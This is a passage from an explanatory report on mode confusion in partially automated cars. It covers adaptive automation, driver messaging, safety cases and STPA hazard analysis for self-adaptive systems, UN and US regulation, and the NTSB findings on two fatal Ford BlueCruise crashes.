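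Several of the nine models have run in a realistic simulator or on real drones, with teams of several people and several drones, which shows that the idea is workable. Testing whether operators lose track less often would require comparing the same missions with and without the models.

A system's model of its operator can be wrong, as when the Ford's software rated the Philadelphia driver as attentive. A car that withheld warnings from drivers it rated as attentive would not have warned that driver. Using such a model to add warnings or give them earlier is safer than using it to remove them.

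### Who should decide when the automation changes?

A system that changes its own level of help is usually called *adaptive automation*, and one that leaves every change to the operator is called *adaptable automation*. *The Effectiveness of Adaptive Automation in Human-Technology Interaction* (Saghafian, Moltubakk et al., 2023) reviewed 14 studies of such systems, six on cars and five on aerospace.

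| | System decides | Operator decides |
|---|---|---|
| Performance in normal conditions | Tends to be better | Tends to be worse |
| Situation awareness | Tends to be lower | Tends to be higher |
| Trust | Tends to be lower | Tends to be higher |
| Workload | Mixed results | Mixed results |

The table gives the general direction of the findings, which Saghafian and colleagues did not combine statistically. Some studies found no significant difference in performance. The workload results may depend on how researchers measured workload. In one study, people felt their workload was lower when they were in control, while another study that also used objective measures favoured the system.

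Each tendency has a plausible reason. A busy operator may not notice that they need help until it is too late, whereas the system can react at once. But an operator who orders a change knows that it has happened, which avoids the indirect mode changes that pilots in Sarter and Woods's studies often missed. Too many adjustments by the system can also disrupt people enough to worsen their performance.

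When operators control the level of automation, they tend to use it conservatively and change the level as little as possible, so they never learn what the other levels do. One of the reviewed studies suggests a compromise in which the system tells the operator that more help is available and the operator decides whether to accept it.

People seem to like having this choice. Evers (2014), in *The Human in the Loop*, showed notices to 62 people before and after software adapted. The participants had no overall favourite among the designs, but they valued being able to understand and control the adaptations. This is evidence of what people prefer, but it is little evidence of whether they would notice a change while driving.

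It makes sense for a car to get the driver's consent before adding automation but not before removing it. When its camera is blocked, the car has to stop steering without waiting for the driver to agree. Before starting hands-free mode, it can wait for the driver to press a button, which leaves less doubt about who chose the change. In the BMW that TNO tested, a driver could start hands-free driving unintentionally by letting go of the wheel.

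### Would more messages make things worse?

Every message competes with the road and with other messages for the driver's attention. If most messages require no action, drivers learn to ignore them all, including the important ones. Designers have to balance this risk against the risk of telling drivers too little. Dönmez Özkan and colleagues count 23 papers that describe existing mode displays as inadequate and 11 that raise the problem of overload.

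The earlier calculation shows why frequent messages are hard to justify. Suppose the example car chimed whenever it passed 65 mph, the speed above which it no longer brakes for stationary vehicles. If the driver then meets a stationary vehicle after only one chime in 10,000, the average benefit of a chime is 20/10,000 = 0.002 units, which is less than the harm from even a trivial distraction.

A single explanation is much more likely to be worthwhile. If the driver remembers the rule, one message before the first motorway trip covers all 10,000 crossings, and its expected benefit is the full 20 units. Drivers forget rules they seldom need, so the car might have to repeat the message a few times a year, but that would still mean thousands fewer messages.

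The objection is therefore strong against announcing everything, but it gives no reason to hide a limit from the driver altogether. Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025), in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, offer several ways to keep important signals noticeable:

- Use different senses, so that signals don't drown each other out.
- Reserve a distinctive sound for the most urgent message.
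- Give related signals a family resemblance, but keep each one recognisable.
- Show a value against its normal range. A marathon runner's slow resting heartbeat can set off a hospital alarm again and again, although it is normal for that person.

They also recommend permanent displays for complex, uncertain situations and pop-up messages for simpler ones. In the example car, a permanent line could list what the driver must do, while pop-ups report sudden changes. The advice draws on 120 articles and on feedback from 21 practitioners who used versions of it to evaluate designs. It is a reasonable starting point, but a manufacturer would still need to test all the messages together, because a chime that works well alone may fail in a car that already has 15 others.

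### Fewer modes

Removing a mode avoids the need for messages about it. The example car has four main states: manual driving, cruise control, hands-on steering and hands-free steering. If each can change into any of the others, there are 4 × 3 = 12 possible changes to understand. Without hands-on steering, there would be 3 × 2 = 6.

The 2018 experiment by Feldhütter and colleagues is some evidence that this would help, because a second level of automation led to more mode errors. Tesla's optional setting to end cruise control along with the steering follows the same principle.

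A system with fewer modes would give the driver less help. If a dirty camera ended cruise control as well as steering assistance, the driver would have to take over speed and steering at once, perhaps in heavy traffic. If a faded lane line ended hands-free mode and there were no hands-on mode to fall back on, the driver would be steering alone after a second's notice. A simpler system could be easier to understand but harder to take over from, so a manufacturer would need to test both understanding and takeover.

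Merging two modes in name only would make matters worse. If a single "Auto" button and icon covered both hands-on and hands-free steering, the menu would look simpler, but the driver would still have to know when to hold the wheel and would no longer have an icon that showed it.

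## How can safety analysis and regulation account for changes the operator has not noticed?

Safety engineers can treat the operator's mental model as another part of the system that may be wrong, and check whether each state change is safe while the operator still believes the old configuration is in place. This step is optional in a hazard analysis designed for self-adaptive systems, and the rules for cars cover only some kinds of change.

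### Safety cases and four types of adaptation

A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular environment. For the example car, one claim might be that cruise control keeps a safe distance on motorways, with brake tests and simulations as evidence. Engineers traditionally finish the safety case before the product goes on sale, but a self-managing system keeps changing afterwards. Diemert and Weber therefore classify adaptations by their effect on both the system's safety and the safety case.

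| Type | What defines it | In the example car | What the safety case must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The adaptation does not affect safety-critical functions | Voice control adjusts to the driver's accent | The voice software cannot interfere with steering or braking |
| I | Engineers list every option in advance and show that each is safe wherever the car may operate | Cruise control chooses a gap of 2, 2.5 or 3 seconds | The car uses only the listed gaps and changes between them safely |
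| II | Engineers list every option in advance, but each is safe only under certain conditions | Cruise control may use a 1.5-second gap on dry roads | The car checks that the road is dry and copes if rain starts |
| III | Engineers cannot list the options in advance or show beforehand that they are safe | The car retrains its steering software to compensate for a weakened actuator | The car's own tests are suitable, and it reverts to a safe version if warning signs appear |

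For Types II and III, the safety case has to change while the system runs. The 2022 classification allowed Type II adaptations only to add conditions, so the example car could not have returned from a 1.5-second gap to a 2-second gap when rain began. Diemert and Weber dropped that restriction in 2023.

They also suggest that the operator of a Type II system should ideally be able to ask which conditions the system's current configuration depends on. This could help a remote assistant who has time to ask, but it would be less useful to a driver who doesn't suspect that the gap has changed.

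Type III leaves the most doubt, because the system evaluates its own new configurations. In one example, a water heater tests a new neural network in simulation before using it. It then records how long the water stays within 5% of the dangerous temperature, and resets itself if the total is too high. A car could similarly record how often its driver brakes hard just after an adaptation, which might indicate that the change surprised the driver.

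In a survey of 51 researchers, more than 70% believed engineers could build self-adaptive systems that cope with unanticipated change (Hezavehi, Weyns and colleagues, 2021, *Uncertainty in Self-Adaptive Systems*). The respondents work on such systems themselves, and the survey lists safety-critical requirements among the unsolved challenges.

### Accidents as failures of control

Nancy Leveson's System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) looks for ways a system can cause harm even if every component works as designed. Older methods mostly look for parts that could break. Ford designed the cruise control in the two Fords to ignore stationary vehicles when the car was traveling above 65 mph, so this could happen without any part breaking.

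STPA treats an accident as a failure of control. Every controller, whether a person or a piece of software, acts on its own model of the thing it controls, which may be wrong. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (Diemert and Weber, 2023) describes the method's four steps. These steps can be applied to the example car at 70 mph, with a stopped lorry ahead and a driver who doesn't brake because they believe the car will.

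1. Identify losses and hazards. The loss is death or injury. The hazard is that the car gets too close to another vehicle to avoid a collision.
2. Model the control structure. The driver controls the car with the pedals, wheel and buttons, and cruise control also operates the brakes. The managing system decides which functions are in force. The driver's feedback comes from the road, the display and the feel of the car. The driver's model contains the rule "the car brakes for anything ahead", while the software's rule stops at 65 mph.
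3. Identify unsafe control actions. The analyst takes each action, such as braking, and uses a set of guide phrases to ask how it could lead to the hazard.
4. Identify causal scenarios. The analyst works out how each unsafe action could come about.

For the driver's braking, the third step might produce these results:

| Guide phrase | Unsafe action |
|---|---|
| Not provided | The driver does not brake for the lorry, and neither does the car |
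| Provided | The driver brakes hard for a lorry in the next lane, with another car close behind |
| Too late | The driver waits for the car to brake and then has too little room |
| Stopped too soon | The driver taps the brake, which switches off cruise control, and expects the car to continue slowing |

In the fourth step, at least three scenarios can explain why the driver didn't brake at all:

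- The driver has always believed that the car brakes for stationary vehicles, and neither the manual nor any trip has contradicted this.
- The driver knows about the limit but hasn't noticed the car's speed creep up from 64 to 70 mph.
- The driver learned to use the car when it braked for stationary vehicles at up to 75 mph, and an update has since lowered the limit.

The driver behaves the same way in all three cases, but the remedies differ. A clear explanation would help with the outdated or mistaken beliefs, but not with the unnoticed speed. Limiting cruise control to 65 mph would remove the hidden rule in every case, but it would also make cruise control less useful on a 70 mph motorway.

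### Adding the operator's mental model

Diemert and Weber's reference structure for self-adaptive systems contains the managed system, the managing system and the knowledge they share. The operator is not a standard element, but a person can appear as an optional higher-level controller that changes the system's goals, or as an outside source of commands. An analysis could include the driver's braking in this way without describing what the driver believed.

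Diemert and Weber analysed a water heater, a wireless sensor network and an underwater vehicle, none of which has a driver who must take over within seconds. The analysis of the underwater vehicle alone produced 45 unsafe control actions, 60 scenarios and 50 safety requirements, so adding a person would lengthen an already long analysis. However, the method allows a person to be included, and two theses that Diemert and Weber cite, by Stringfellow (2010) and France (2017), extend STPA to human and organisational factors. Bishop, Harrington and colleagues (2023) also adapted STPA to find sources of mode confusion.

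Diemert and Weber check whether the software could miss an update to its knowledge, receive it late or record it incorrectly. Many of their checks would also suit the driver's mental model. After each adaptation, an analyst can ask whether the driver could miss the change, learn of it late or misunderstand it. The car's new configuration may be safe with a driver who understands it but dangerous with one who thinks the old one is still active, so the analyst has to examine both cases.

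An adaptation's type can change once the analysis considers whether the operator notices it. Suppose engineers have classified the switch from hands-free to hands-on steering as Type I because the steering software is safe on every road where the car may use it. If the driver doesn't notice the switch, nobody is holding the wheel. The hands-on configuration is therefore safe only if the driver's hands are on the wheel, which makes the switch Type II. The car can check whether the driver's hands are on the wheel, but it cannot directly check whether the driver knows why they must be there.

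Even a Type 0 adaptation may affect safety. If the display rearranged its icons to suit the driver's habits, the steering and brakes would work as before, but the driver might look for a warning in the wrong place.

In a Dutch project, Van der Ploeg and colleagues divide the causes of mode confusion into three categories that can help analysts find such scenarios: incorrect perception of what the system is doing, incorrect knowledge of how it works, and incorrect interpretation of what that means for safety. For example, a driver may feel the car slow on a hill and think that cruise control has detected the traffic ahead. Another may believe that emergency braking detects every kind of obstacle, and a third may know the system's limits but underestimate the danger of looking away. These categories are broader than mode confusion as defined here, but they are useful prompts for the fourth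 step of STPA.

The project applied them within ISO 21448, a safety standard for hazards that arise without a fault. The Dutch infrastructure ministry is considering whether to add human factors to the approval of new vehicles and wanted to know whether the standard could help assess how a car interacts with its driver.

It is still unclear how much these analyses improve safety. Diemert and Weber applied their version of STPA to three systems, but did not test whether it finds more hazards than ordinary STPA or whether different analysts would reach the same results. They also described only one or two scenarios for each unsafe action, because there are so many possible combinations. Analysts who include the driver would also have to decide which of the driver's possible mistaken beliefs are plausible.

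### What United Nations rules require drivers to be told

Many countries outside the United States approve vehicles under United Nations regulations. Three of them bear directly on state changes.

Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping at Level 3. The car must show whether the system is active and alert the driver to take over when the system can no longer continue. If the driver doesn't respond, the car must wait at least 10 seconds after the request before it begins to stop, except after a severe failure. These rules address the change of responsibility well, but drivers may still not know how to take over. The BMW driver in the Dutch tests understood the request but didn't know which action the car would accept.

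*UN Regulation No 171*, published by the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE, 2024), covers Level 2 driver control assistance and came into force on 22 September 2024. Its introduction states that drivers "always remain responsible for vehicle control" and must permanently monitor both the surroundings and the system. The regulation requires the car to display the system's status and to warn drivers who stop paying attention. But a general duty to monitor doesn't specify what drivers should watch for. Someone who knows that they must supervise the car may still expect it to brake for a stopped lorry when travelling at 70 mph.

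The regulation is changing quickly, particularly on manoeuvres that the car starts itself, such as lane changes. In 2026 a UN working party adopted draft amendments that strengthen driver monitoring and extend what the rules allow for hands-free driving and car-initiated manoeuvres. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, reports that Norway welcomed the stronger monitoring but worried that the changes would bring driver assistance too close to automated driving. That concern is reasonable, because when a car starts its own manoeuvres, the driver has more behaviour to predict and is still responsible for it.

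A British proposal from May 2026 would require manufacturers to describe what the system does if it finds that the driver has disengaged during a manoeuvre, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). This would bring driver inattention into the manufacturer's safety argument, but would not cover an attentive driver who is mistaken about the system's state.

Under Regulation 156, which covers software updates, the manufacturer must be able to tell the user before an over-the-air update about the update's purpose, any changes to the vehicle's functions, how long it will take and which functions will be unavailable during it. The user must also be able to find out whether the update succeeded, according to the copy of the regulation on Lexploria, a legal research site. Slides by Zastrow (2021), of the carmaker Stellantis, list the same information.

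These requirements suit state changes better than a general reminder to pay attention, because they include information about what has changed. But they concern only whether that information is available, so a manufacturer could meet them without checking that the driver has understood it. They also apply to new software from the manufacturer, and would not normally cover a following distance that drifts as the existing software learns from its driver.

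If an automated car cannot continue, it has to reach a "minimal risk condition", usually by stopping. *Automated vehicles* (Kröger and Brettin, 2026) explains that EU rules allow a fully automated car to leave this condition only after its own checks or a remote operator has confirmed that the cause is gone. The rules give little guidance on how the operator should confirm this, or what to do if the car has only partly recovered. Kröger and Brettin list nearly 30 reasons for such a stop, from ice to a software error, and conclude that operators are likely to make mistakes. An operator who can see the road but not which functions have failed might restart a car that should stay stopped.

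### The US position

The United States has no federal performance standard for Level 2 driver monitoring and no comprehensive guidelines for designing Level 2 systems. The NTSB notes that the Department of Transportation's four automated vehicle policies cover only Levels 3 to 5. Kröger and Brettin write that Europe approves automated vehicles before sale, while the United States relies on manufacturers' voluntary safety assessments. The US regulator can still order action on safety defects, and it obtained the Autopilot recall described earlier.

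A new US rule would reduce the harm from a system limit even if the driver never notices it. By September 2029, most new light vehicles must have automatic emergency braking that avoids hitting a stationary vehicle at up to 62 mph, including at night. Between 62 and about 90 mph, the brakes must activate but need not prevent the collision.

The NTSB calculated that in a crash like San Antonio, if the Ford had begun braking at 1 g 146 feet from the Honda, it would have hit the car at about 39 mph instead of 74. According to research the NTSB cited, the risk of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision is 76% at 74 mph and below 1% at 39 mph. The rule does not guarantee this result, because it sets no minimum speed reduction at speeds above 62 mph, but it is still a good example of a remedy that works even if the driver's mental model is wrong.

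US crash-recorder rules do less to establish what the driver knew. A 2024 amendment extended the recording from 5 seconds to 20 and increased it from two readings a second to ten, but did not add data on partial automation. The government planned to consider adding such data, then dropped the plan in 2025. The EU already requires recorders to capture the state of safety and accident-avoidance systems, which in practice includes much of what Level 2 does.

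### What the US safety board recommended

After the two Ford crashes, the NTSB (2026) sent six new recommendations in letters dated 14 April and asked for replies within 90 days, but it cannot enforce the recommendations.

| To | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Department of Transportation | Issue guidelines for Level 2 systems, including which safety functions must run together and a maximum speed based on what the system can do |
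| NHTSA | Require cars to notify the manufacturer of crashes that it must report |
| NHTSA | Require cars to record the automation's availability, use, refusals to start, alerts and faults |
| NHTSA | Require driver monitoring that detects repeated short glances away and objects held in the line of sight |
| Ford | Improve driver monitoring in new vehicles in the same way |
| Ford | Keep emergency braking on during BlueCruise, and limit speeding through its speed assistance |

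The monitoring proposals address the behaviour that the San Antonio camera recorded. Euro NCAP, a European safety rating programme, gives its top ratings only to cars that can detect when a driver has looked away from the road for a total of 10 seconds within a 30-second period. Only a look at the road lasting at least 2 seconds resets the count. A system that met this test would probably have warned the San Antonio driver, who kept looking away and glanced back only briefly. The driver's response is less certain, since earlier alerts had not stopped them looking away.

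The NTSB did not specifically ask Ford to tell owners about the 65 mph rule in any of its six recommendations. It reasons that familiarity with a system is only a first step, and that warnings have limited effect on drivers who disengage. It prefers designs that keep drivers involved and safety functions that operate together. This approach suits overreliance, which the NTSB found in both crashes. Disclosing the rule would be an inexpensive additional measure for drivers who are attentive but misinformed.

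*NTSB says 'automation overreliance' contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024* (Skores, 2026) reports that Ford promised to give the recommendations "serious consideration" and emphasised that the investigation had found no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise. Ford had already made one of the recommended changes in newer software. *Safety board recommends changes to Ford BlueCruise after fatal crashes* (Noble) reports that from version 1.4, drivers must have emergency braking on to use BlueCruise. The cars in both crashes had version 1.0.

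On speeding, Ford answered that drivers are always responsible for adjusting their speed and that they cannot use BlueCruise above 80 mph. But the NTSB found that the 80 mph limit applies only to hands-free mode, while hands-on BlueCruise works at up to 113 mph. A driver told only that BlueCruise stops at 80 mph could misunderstand what happens when the car passes that speed.

NHTSA has responded mostly with investigation and research, neither of which requires manufacturers to change anything. CBT News' *NTSB to hold hearing on BlueCruise crashes* reports that the agency upgraded its own BlueCruise investigation to an engineering analysis in January 2025, and the analysis was still open when the NTSB issued its findings. In July 2025, NHTSA told the NTSB that it had enough expertise to develop driver-monitoring standards by itself, and it presented some early research results that November.

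### Is the driver responsible, or the design?

Manufacturers argue that a Level 2 driver has agreed to supervise the car and remains responsible for it. Ford's manual tells drivers to keep their eyes on the road at all times, and its cars warn those who look away. In both crashes, a driver ahead of the Ford steered around the stopped vehicles, although the one in Philadelphia then lost control and hit a barrier. Ford has also told regulators that most incidents resulted from inattention or misuse. CLEPA, the European suppliers' association, similarly welcomed Regulation 171 as keeping the driver "fully responsible" for monitoring.

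Critics reply that manufacturers know drivers will make certain mistakes and still sell systems that encourage those mistakes. The Wall Street Journal's *Hands-Free Driving Systems Confuse Drivers, but Carmakers Push for More* describes confidential Ford documents from 2018 and 2019 reporting that some test drivers misunderstood features, stopped watching the road or failed to respond to warnings. According to Jacobs, in *Ford's hands-free BlueCruise under federal safety review following fatal crashes*, this research included a trial of General Motors' Super Cruise in which 80% of participants missed critical cues when the system disengaged, and a quarter thought the car could still steer if it lost the lane markings.

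Those trials took place before BlueCruise went on sale, and Ford says it then improved the graphics and alerts. The results show that Ford knew about the risk, but they don't show how many of its customers are confused today. Ford says neither customer feedback nor its own research has found signs of confusion since the launch. Customer feedback is weak evidence, because a driver with a mistaken belief often has no reason to complain until something goes wrong.

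Ford also claims that BlueCruise is safer than unassisted driving if drivers pay attention, and cites more than half a billion miles of use. To show this, Ford would also need a reliable count of crashes and a comparison with similar drivers on similar roads. The claim also depends on drivers paying attention, and whether they do is the point in dispute. A 2024 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, cited by the NTSB, found no lower crash rate in Nissan and BMW cars with Level 2 systems than in similar cars with only crash-avoidance features.

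Other research cited by the NTSB suggests that design affects how drivers behave. The share of owners comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving ranged from 12% to 52% across three manufacturers' systems. Different brands may attract different drivers, so design may not explain the whole gap. But other work found that drivers stay more engaged when the car shares the steering with them and follows the lane less precisely.

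People disagree partly because they use "responsible" in two senses. A court may ask whether the driver did what the law required, while a safety engineer asks which change would make another crash less likely. The Philadelphia driver, who was drunk and speeding, can be to blame even if better monitoring or a lower speed limit in the software might have saved two lives.

The manufacturers' argument is weakest for limits they have not disclosed. A driver who doesn't know about the 65 mph rule may reasonably wait for the car to brake, and at motorway speed even a short wait can be too long. The manufacturers could reply that a driver who watches the road and brakes whenever necessary never needs to know about the rule, but that assumes the driver won't wait for the car to brake first.
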